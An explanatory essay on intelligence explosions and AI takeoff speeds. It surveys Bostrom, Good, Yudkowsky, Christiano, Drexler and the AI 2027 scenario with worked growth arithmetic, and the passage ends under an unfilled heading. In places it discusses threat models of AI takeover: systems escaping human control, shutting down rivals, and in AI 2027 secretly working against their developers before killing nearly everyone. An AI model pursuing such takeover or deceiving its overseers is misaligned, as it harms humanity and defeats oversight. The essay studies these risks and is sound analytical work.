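# Sudden advances in machine intelligence: how they could happen, what powers a superintelligence would have, and which choices would decide the outcome

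## Basic terms, and how the question came to be asked

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed it up, the resulting better systems speed it up further, and machine ability rises far above the human level in a short time. Much of the interest in the idea comes from the possibility that whoever controlled the resulting system, or the system itself if nobody controlled it, might hold more power than any government has ever had. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued about the idea since the 1960s. They still disagree about whether it would happen, partly over facts about the world and partly because they use the same words in different ways.

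### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that outperformed the best physicists, programmers, generals and negotiators at their own jobs would qualify, but the chess program Deep Fritz does not, because it can only play chess. The definition does not specify what the system is made of or whether it is conscious.

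Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom pictures it as a curve that begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and tools of a developed country in 2014, passes the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, and ends vastly above that. At some point along the curve, the system reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. If a machine reached the adult's level in 2030 and far surpassed humanity's combined ability in 2033, the takeoff would have lasted three years.

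Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. Some writers use the phrase more strictly. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, while Fortune (2026) describes it as AI building the next generation "with little human intervention". The looser sense is more useful for thinking about speed, because the feedback starts long before AI development can proceed without humans.

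However, feedback alone does not cause an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, gives an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spent half a percent of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. This is recursive improvement, but the effect is too small to notice. If Google's products did nearly all of the employees' work, the same 10% gain would speed up the next round by nearly 10%.

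An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating for a time. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year, and every round makes the researchers 10% faster. If each round needs the same amount of work, the rounds take 1 year, then 1/1.1 years, then 1/1.21 years, and infinitely many rounds would fit into eleven years. If each round instead needs 10% more work than the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every round takes a year and growth stays at 10% a year. No real process would complete the first series, but much of the technical argument is about the difference between these two cases.

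A decisive strategic advantage is a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*. Whether a technology provides one depends on what everyone else has, so a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. A state that could devastate all its rivals but could not stop them from striking back would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

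In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Possible examples are a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. A decisive advantage does not by itself create a singleton, because its holder may never use it. A singleton could also form without a conqueror, for instance if a single self-enforcing moral code spread to everyone.

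### A chain with four links

The usual analysis follows roughly the order of Bostrom's book. Machine ability increases suddenly, which brings powers that people lack. Those powers put the system, or its owner, decisively ahead of everyone else, and the choices of whoever is ahead then settle the outcome for the rest. No step follows necessarily from the one before it, though it is easy to assume that each does.

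The jump may not come, because ability may instead climb over decades while institutions keep up. Or it may come but bring less power than its size suggests. Anthropic, which takes the prospect of self-improving AI seriously, points out that more intelligence does not let anyone find out sooner what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections earlier than a constitution allows. *Superintelligence 6* reports a related objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, that thinking faster would speed up progress only until slower processes got in the way.

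Great powers, in turn, need not produce a decisive advantage. Several companies or countries might have similar systems within weeks of each other, or the weaker side might keep enough weapons to make conquest pointless. The effects of a decisive advantage also depend on how its holder uses it. Bostrom describes a machine singleton that would guarantee security and otherwise leave people alone, so that they would hardly notice it. He also argues that a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state, because there would be no neighbours to overtake it, take in people who leave, or serve as a model for reform.

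Someone who gives each of the four links a 70% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 24%. The figures are only an illustration, but they show how a person can find every step likely and the conclusion unlikely. The 24% covers only one of several routes, so a broken link is less reassuring than it looks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* imagined a stock-trading program, far from superintelligent in general, that arranged its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions. Such a program would have power over people without an intelligence explosion.

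Choices also affect the outcome of a jump in machine intelligence. Bostrom argues that if the jump is very quick, the outcome depends essentially on preparations people made before it began.

### How fast is fast?

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three bands by their length, and the reason for the bands is what people could still do in each.

| Takeoff | Length | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties and build ways to enforce them |
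| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and systems to the new problem, with little time to analyse it or build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond simple actions planned in advance |

A moderate takeoff might be short enough for a small group of insiders to keep secret, yet long enough for mass protests and for rivals to compete for advantage. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable because he expected design effort to surge at about the time further improvement became easier. He concedes in the same chapter that no change so large has ever happened so quickly. The nearest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries or millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades or centuries.

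Other writers divide the scale differently. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. Bostrom would call both a six-month takeoff and a five-year takeoff moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth instead of the length of the takeoff. As AI Impacts records it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times any rate the modern world economy has sustained, so even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would feel like an upheaval to anyone living through it.

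Dating the start of takeoff has also become harder as the technology has advanced. Bostrom's curve requires a moment when a machine reaches human level, but real systems have improved faster at some tasks than at others. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree by years about when takeoff began. Anthropic, for example, reported in 2026 that Claude was already superhuman at speeding up a small training program towards a fixed target, while people were still much better at deciding which problems were worth working on.

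### Four questions that tend to merge

People who argue over "fast" and "slow" takeoff may disagree about speed, but also about whether progress is smooth or comes in a jump, whether one project pulls far ahead of the others, and whether AI itself causes the acceleration (a surge of money and computer chips could do so too). The answers can combine in almost any way, but the literature has often treated them as one question. Bostrom (2009), a short essay titled *Superintelligence* like the later book, offered a choice between a transition "abrupt and singular" and one "more gradual and multi-polar", which ties the pace of change to the number of winners. The 2014 book more carefully separated the date of a takeoff from its steepness, and both from the share of the world economy that takes part.

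The positions of four people show why the questions need to be kept separate. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and the best-known defender of a sudden jump. Robin Hanson is an economist who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky on the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, agrees with Christiano on some points and with Yudkowsky on others. The table adapts *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, on Issa Rice's wiki. Its proxy for speed is whether the world changes a great deal before AI reaches the critical level of ability.

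| | Great changes beforehand? | Smooth progress? | One project far ahead? | Does AI drive an explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano has written that an intelligence explosion seems very likely, which surprises people who take "slow takeoff" to mean that there will be no explosion. He disputes only what the world would look like before it happens.

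Hanson's "probably not" is the least certain entry, and Rice put a question mark on it. Hanson accepts that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether a single AI system could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson estimates that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Bostrom calculated that another shift of similar size would make it double about every two weeks. Even growth that fast could leave no one in charge.

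Kokotajlo's row, which simplifies a view that covers several scenarios, combines smooth progress with a runaway leader. Rice found the combination a little odd, and suspected that anyone with a decisive advantage could soon produce a jump anyway. But the leader can pull ahead without a jump. If two projects follow the same smooth curve six months apart, and ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If ability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. This arithmetic doesn't show whether a factor of 64 on some measure of ability would give the leader power over the follower.

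### From Good to the automated researcher

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the idea in 1965 in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine"; History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats the paper as the origin of the concept. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later made the term "singularity" famous, but it took on so many meanings that Bostrom stopped using it. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the idea at length on a blog, in what people now call the Foom debate, and they later debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Bostrom's 2014 book brought the question to a much wider public. He wrote that machine superintelligence seemed somewhat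 likely to arrive sometime this century, but did not claim that a breakthrough was close. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met that goal, and gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which according to Fortune would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

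By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading developers and could finish research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. People still set the research priorities and decided which systems to train further, pause or release. OpenAI was working towards AI that improves itself, but had written in September that it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

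## The view that one system could jump ahead suddenly

People who expect a sudden jump think the first AI system to do most of the work of improving itself may leave everyone else behind before they can react. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both defend versions of this view, building on a paragraph Good published in 1965.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so if people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine could presumably design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural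 circuitry" and wrote that human survival depended on building one early.

The definition and the premise about design are hard to dispute, but the conclusion also depends on the gains not shrinking. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110. If every later step adds half as much as the step before, each machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 120 and there is no explosion. If every step instead adds 10%, the 25th successor scores over 1,000. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

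Good also attached the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which appears in a longer excerpt on the reading site Bookmate but not in Yudkowsky's quotation. According to quotations on organism.earth, he forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't damage his argument, which is about what would happen after such a machine existed.

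Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion requires less than Good assumed. A machine could start one by being very good at AI research, even if it were poor at other things, such as charming people. It might not even need to match human computer scientists, because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding. Yudkowsky guesses that the level needed to start an explosion is well below that of a fast machine version of the mathematician John von Neumann that could work on many problems in parallel, though he calls this guess very uncertain.

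### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

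The reactor example shows that speed depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return per round, though Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as evidence about minds. An AI that improved itself by 0.1% every hour for a year would end up about 6,300 times as capable. This is why Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to rewrite its own code or rent more processors long before it builds chip factories, which take years.

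He distinguishes three possibilities. If each equal gain in ability takes exponentially more effort, k is below 1 and self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to the world economy's growth without any one system pulling far ahead, a position he attributes to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, there is an intelligence explosion.

His main evidence for the third possibility is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same overall anatomy, yet humans have gone to the Moon. Natural selection produced this difference from random mutations. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, a much earlier relative with a smaller brain. The fossils should show that kind of slowdown if each gain in intelligence had needed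 ten times the effort of the one before.

The brain's energy use supports the same conclusion. The brain takes about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had allowed it to do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the descendants would have used the saved energy elsewhere and brains would have shrunk over time. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better organisation made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

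Yudkowsky calls the step from evolution to AI "folding in". Natural selection acted on our ancestors from outside and made them steadily more intelligent, though its own power to improve them stayed about the same. A self-improving AI would apply its growing ability to the next improvement, so its gains should come faster and faster. But it might also be too weak to start improving itself. Yudkowsky therefore expects such systems either to stall without outside help or to improve rapidly, with only a narrow range in between.

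One could object that competition among early humans depended increasingly on intelligence, so even small gains came to be strongly selected for. Yudkowsky replies with a standard result from genetics, that a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and needs some 875 generations to do so in a population of half a million. Mutations with much smaller benefits nearly always disappear, so brain evolution would have stopped if the benefit of each mutation had fallen steeply. But this argument sets a minimum for a mutation's reproductive benefit, not for its effect on thinking ability. He concedes that a small gain in thinking ability could bring a large reproductive benefit, for example if everyone preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer.

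A more serious difficulty is that much of human power may come from a single event, the development of language, which let people build on each other's discoveries. No individual brain worked out how to reach the Moon. An AI trained on human writing already has that benefit and can't gain it a second time. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only a little way past this threshold, since they can't copy skills between brains or make a thousand duplicates of their best scientist. He also expects further thresholds, such as the ability to rewrite one's own source code, but admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such claims.

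The fossils are good evidence against a barrier between apes and humans, but much weaker evidence about how steeply returns rise above the human level. They cover only one lineage, and Yudkowsky himself says we can learn very little about the size of the returns from the fourfold growth in brain size. Estimates from the history of AI software are more direct evidence on that question.

### Bostrom's equation

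Bostrom put the question of speed into one line:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how difficult the system is to improve. Nobody has units for any of these quantities, and Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative. *Superintelligence 6* describes it as true by definition, so any forecast has to come from assumptions about how effort and difficulty change.

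The important moment for effort is the crossover, when the system starts to supply more of it than people do. Doubling the system's contribution raises total effort by only 10% if people still supply nine-tenths of it, but by 90% if the system supplies that share.

The table shows four combinations. In each, intelligence (I) starts at 1 and at first rises at a rate of 1 unit a year.

| Effort | Difficulty | Units gained per year | I after 6 months | I after 1 year | I after 10 years |
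|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Grows in proportion to I | Constant | I | 1.6 | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| Grows in proportion to I | Falls in proportion to 1/I | I² | 2 | Infinite | – |
| Grows in proportion to I | Rises in proportion to I² | 1/I | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

In the first case, the system doesn't contribute to its own improvement as it gets smarter. The same researchers go on doing the same amount of work, so its intelligence grows linearly.

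Growth in the second case is exponential, because twice the intelligence is assumed to do twice the useful work. Exponential growth can be slow, as with the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. Bostrom suggests that doublings could take seconds in some scenarios, but this further assumes that improvements can happen at electronic speed.

Intelligence becomes infinite in the third case because every gain is assumed to make the next one easier. Bostrom's example of work that gets easier is the last part of a jigsaw puzzle, when few pieces and few gaps remain. Even a weaker effect would be enough: if the yearly gain were I to the power 1.1 instead of I squared, intelligence would still become infinite, but after ten years instead of one. No real system would reach infinity. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of Bostrom from Yudkowsky's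 institute, quotes Bostrom's warning about a curve that reaches infinity after 18 months. He says its assumptions would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

In the fourth case, difficulty rises faster than effort. The system works harder on itself every year but improves less, as happens when researchers find the easy improvements first. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines the borderline case, where difficulty and effort both rise in proportion to intelligence, and finds that growth becomes close to linear. Bostrom does mention that difficulty could rise, although Benthall writes that he doesn't. Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff could still happen if effort rose quickly enough, and the arithmetic partly supports him. If difficulty rose only with the square root of intelligence, intelligence would reach 36 after ten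 years and progress would still be accelerating, though far more slowly than in the exponential case.

After six months, the highest figure in the table is only about 1.4 times the lowest. With no agreed way to measure intelligence, an observer would have trouble telling early on which curve progress was following.

Benthall gives a reason to expect self-improvement to get harder. Much of intelligence is prediction, and a system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Perfect accuracy can't be improved, and hardware limits speed. Starting assumptions that don't come from data are good only by luck, and new data has to come from the outside world. This seems right about a program that can only edit itself, but it doesn't show how close existing systems are to the limits. Yudkowsky's imagined AI also does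 more than edit itself, since it buys or steals computing power.

Bostrom expects AI to be easy to improve around the human level, partly because progress could stay hidden until a system reaches that level. Suppose a system has a specialised part that always scores 10 and a general reasoning part that scores 2 and doubles every year, and that it uses whichever gives the better answer. For more than two years its overall score stays at 10 and the research looks stuck. The score then reaches 16 at the end of the third year and 32 a year later. Bostrom also cites Yudkowsky's remark that the village idiot and Einstein seem far apart to us but may be close together on a scale that includes mice, so an AI could pass from one to the other in about a month.

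A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* noticed that these two arguments explain how people might mistake low difficulty for high, but not why difficulty would be low. Bostrom's other suggestions include spare computing power (a hardware overhang) and a store of unread human knowledge. An AI that read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Another commenter asked why an AI would reach human level without having read most of the internet on the way. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of text from the start, so little of this store is left unread by the time the takeoff begins.

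### Why they expect a single winner

An intelligence explosion could in principle advance every project together. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead because ideas cross borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because genes for better brains could not pass between the two species.

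He expects leading AI projects to be more like the two species. The projects would keep their methods secret, and their systems might differ so much that an improvement to one would be useless in another. The leader's gains would then compound before anyone could copy them. In his example, a seven-day lead grows until the leading AI can shut down or restrict any competitor.

The third case in the table shows how this could happen. If a rival follows the same curve seven days behind, the leader is twice as capable as the rival a week before the formula becomes infinite, 8 times as capable a day before, and 169 times as capable an hour before. If the rival could copy everything within a day, the leader would be only twice as capable with a day to go. On the exponential curve a fixed delay gives a fixed ratio, and on the linear and slowing curves the ratio shrinks towards 1. A runaway lead therefore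 requires both secrecy and very steep growth, and any real curve would flatten somewhere before the last hour.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion. In a passage Hanson quotes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Bostrom writes that an intelligence explosion encourages "a winner-take-all dynamic" and that a singleton is likely unless projects collaborate extensively beforehand. Yudkowsky is a little less sure. He came to take a shared explosion more seriously because chess programs improved faster once programmers began to share their code, and because Hanson argued that successful AI designs would become more alike. He still leans towards a single winner, mostly because he expects returns large enough to outweigh everything else, so his forecast is no stronger than his case for such returns.

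### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Hanson thinks the mistake in all of this is treating intelligence as something a system can have more or less of. In his review of Bostrom's book, he describes intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. Doing well across those tasks takes thousands of good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve intelligence. He compares Bostrom's picture to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. The computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly complained that Bostrom assumes intelligence has a single, potentially infinite value.

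MIRI replies that the single number is a simplification, and that Bostrom himself suggests using a profile of many abilities instead. It prefers Chalmers's version of the argument, which avoids the word "intelligence". Chalmers argues that people can plausibly create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems can create better programmers in turn. If other reasoning abilities tend to rise with programming ability, they will increase explosively too. MIRI expects the gains to be uneven, and thinks a self-improving AI is more likely to become good at electrical engineering than at impressionist painting.

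This answers Davis's objection but only part of Hanson's. The argument no longer depends on a single quantity, but it does require that gains in programming ability lead to gains in the other abilities. MIRI lists it as an open question whether those abilities would keep up or lag far behind. Hanson would add that getting better at innovation is itself hundreds of separate problems. Anthropic's report of uneven abilities in Claude shows that a system can be good at some parts of AI research and weaker at others.

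Uneven abilities don't rule out a sudden jump, however. Yudkowsky thinks it possible that an AI could do little to improve itself until it was as good at computer science as the people building it. Its builders would have to supply the missing skills, perhaps for years, and rapid improvement would begin only once the AI had the last important one.

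## The view that progress will be fast but continuous and shared

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the world radically before any very powerful one existed. He doubted that a self-improving AI would acquire its last important skill in a world that still looked normal.

Christiano's reason is competition. A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will finish it first. He also argued that if a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth somebody's while to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect six months of enormous profits.

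He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have set off the explosion.

Christiano thought nuclear weapons were the best historical counterexample to continuous progress, but he could explain the jump in explosive power. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. He wanted an equally specific reason before expecting a jump in AI.

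If he is right, whoever builds the most powerful system will have rivals with systems almost as good. The outcome would depend on the usual bargaining and competition between governments and large companies, and people would have some time to test weaker systems before dangerous ones arrived.

### What the doubling test measures

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Past growth mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

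The test is precise enough to bet on, but it doesn't quite measure smoothness. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI-driven part can grow steadily for years and barely affect the total, because it starts out so small.

Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and the rest grows at 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, total output completes a four-year doubling about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If the AI part grows fivefold every year, the one-year doubling begins about half a year before the four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though growth is smooth in both cases.

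### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in an online chat in September 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

Yudkowsky's favourite precedents were inventions that seemed to come from nowhere, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first nuclear reactor and AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. He pointed out that no currency launched a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Christiano preferred to cite chess programs, ships, computers and the world economy, which all improved fairly steadily. Alexander complained that there are enough precedents to support either side.

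Christiano, however, thought AlphaGo looked sudden because a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers and small teams had been working on. He expected such jumps to become rare once companies were spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars on AI, because somebody would already have made the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky replied that the money may go to the wrong approaches. The world spent a lot on transport before 1903, but very little of it on anything like the Wrights' approach. Similarly, one group could spend a billion dollars on the method that leads to superintelligence before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. Christiano's argument therefore depends on investors recognising the right approach as well as having money. Christiano accepted that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion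 to $1 trillion in a single year.

They also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Alexander calculated that if AI history ran at the same relative pace as animal evolution, the seven million years between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and modern humans would correspond to about one year. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could hugely improve abilities that nothing had yet improved. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so they shouldn't miss such gains. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because natural selection prepared our ancestors for chipping stone and outwitting each other, yet the same brains could also build nuclear reactors. He concluded that some small design changes must bring very wide abilities.

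I think Christiano's reply weakens the analogy without removing it.

This argument explains why chimpanzees were so bad at technology. But developers can deliberately improve only the abilities they know how to measure, and a change could still improve other abilities by accident.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether regulation would keep AI progress from raising world output early enough to serve as a warning. Yudkowsky expected output to grow at roughly its usual rate until AI killed everyone. He said that designing a vaccine already takes about a day and that most of the delay is the years spent getting permission to sell it, so faster design adds little to output. Self-driving cars need approval too, but an AI that escaped human control would act without it. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres leave plenty of room for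 growth, and that some countries would surely allow it. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, economic statistics would give little warning even of a gradual takeoff.

The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and a large effect on programming well before anything dramatic. That is roughly what happened, but Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two would surprise him much. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores that July. The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. It shows that progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it came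 in a jump.

### Continuous progress can still be fast and dangerous

In 2021 Christiano described AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after three. If that pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but very steeply. Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

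Christiano's forecasts have become much more alarming. The notes to his 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described his timelines as relatively modest, with a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave three public lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. If development continued as fast as possible, he thought the risk over those three years was "something like a coin flip".

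In a new interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he gave figures for the coming year, speaking as a private citizen. He put the risk of takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. Only the 10% figure allows for a slowdown, so dividing it by the one-in-three figure does not give the chance that superintelligence would lead to takeover.

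His reasoning still fits the view he held in 2018. He expects automating AI development to rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour, the feedback he described in 2021. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month helped change his mind about the timing. But he no longer expects continuity to offer much reassurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

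The takeoff in his new forecast could even count as fast by his old test. Suppose superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output doubled during 2028. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. If it grew about 3% a year for the first three years, it would have to grow 83% in 2027. The takeoff would still count as slow if output took several years to respond to superintelligence. Alexander reported in 2022, though, that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

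Shared progress is not necessarily reassuring either. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a leading company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and carry on.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Bostrom's institute, took the idea of shared progress further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could reach superhuman ability at every task without any single system having general goals of its own. Customers would instead use a large collection of services, each with a limited task and budget and a point at which it stops.

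In Drexler's picture, AI services would help develop better services, which would then speed up further development. One service might propose designs for new AI systems, another write the code, and others prepare data or test the results. None of them would rewrite itself or have goals that extended beyond its task. The collection would also include services for building new services, so it could take on any task that a superintelligent agent could. People could inspect the results at each stage and have separately built systems check each other.

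Drexler claimed that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building an agent that ran everything, though he didn't claim that agents were impossible. The obvious objection is that somebody would build such an agent anyway, since a system that acts for itself is quicker than one that waits for instructions.

So far Drexler has been more right about how AI would be developed than about what developers would build. AI increasingly helps to develop AI, and people still direct the work. But developers have mostly built general models that can translate, program and do mathematics, and now sell these models as agents that work for long periods on their own. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same faults, so they are less useful for checking each other than Drexler's separate services would be.

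### AI 2027, a mixed case

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes steady progress with very few winners. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The table lists the main milestones, with the scenario's estimates of how many times faster AI research would go than with human researchers alone.

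| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human programmers | 5 times |
| August 2027 | AI outperforms the best human AI researchers | 25 times |
| November 2027 | AI is far better than any human at AI research | 250 times |
| December 2027 | AI is far better than any human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

Each system in the story is a recognisable improvement on the one before, as Christiano would expect. However, the whole sequence takes nine months, so a lead of a few months could produce the single winner that Kokotajlo thinks possible. In the story, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027 and gathers its researchers into one national project, which leaves two serious contenders.

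In the autumn, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, a small committee decides to keep racing, and the AI systems eventually take over and kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company returns to a safer model, the US government helps it take over its rivals' computing power, and a handful of people end up with enormous influence. The world economy plays little part in either decision, because the dangerous systems appear before most businesses have adapted to the earlier ones.

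Kokotajlo's team compared the scenario with events in February 2026. They found that progress on what they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the 23 months between publication and the first milestone would become 35, moving the milestone from March 2027 to March 2028. This simple adjustment may mislead, because most of the scenario's acceleration comes after the period they graded. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2029. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team had dramatically shortened its forecasts by November 2026.

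## The view that bottlenecks will keep progress and power spread out

In *AI 2027* the world economy hardly matters, because one company's research runs so far ahead of it. Several economists, computer scientists and technology writers doubt that this could happen. They accept that AI is improving quickly and already helps build its successors. But they think AI research depends on many things that AI can't speed up much, which would tie progress to the rest of the world and keep any one project from getting far ahead of the others.

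### Many parts from many makers

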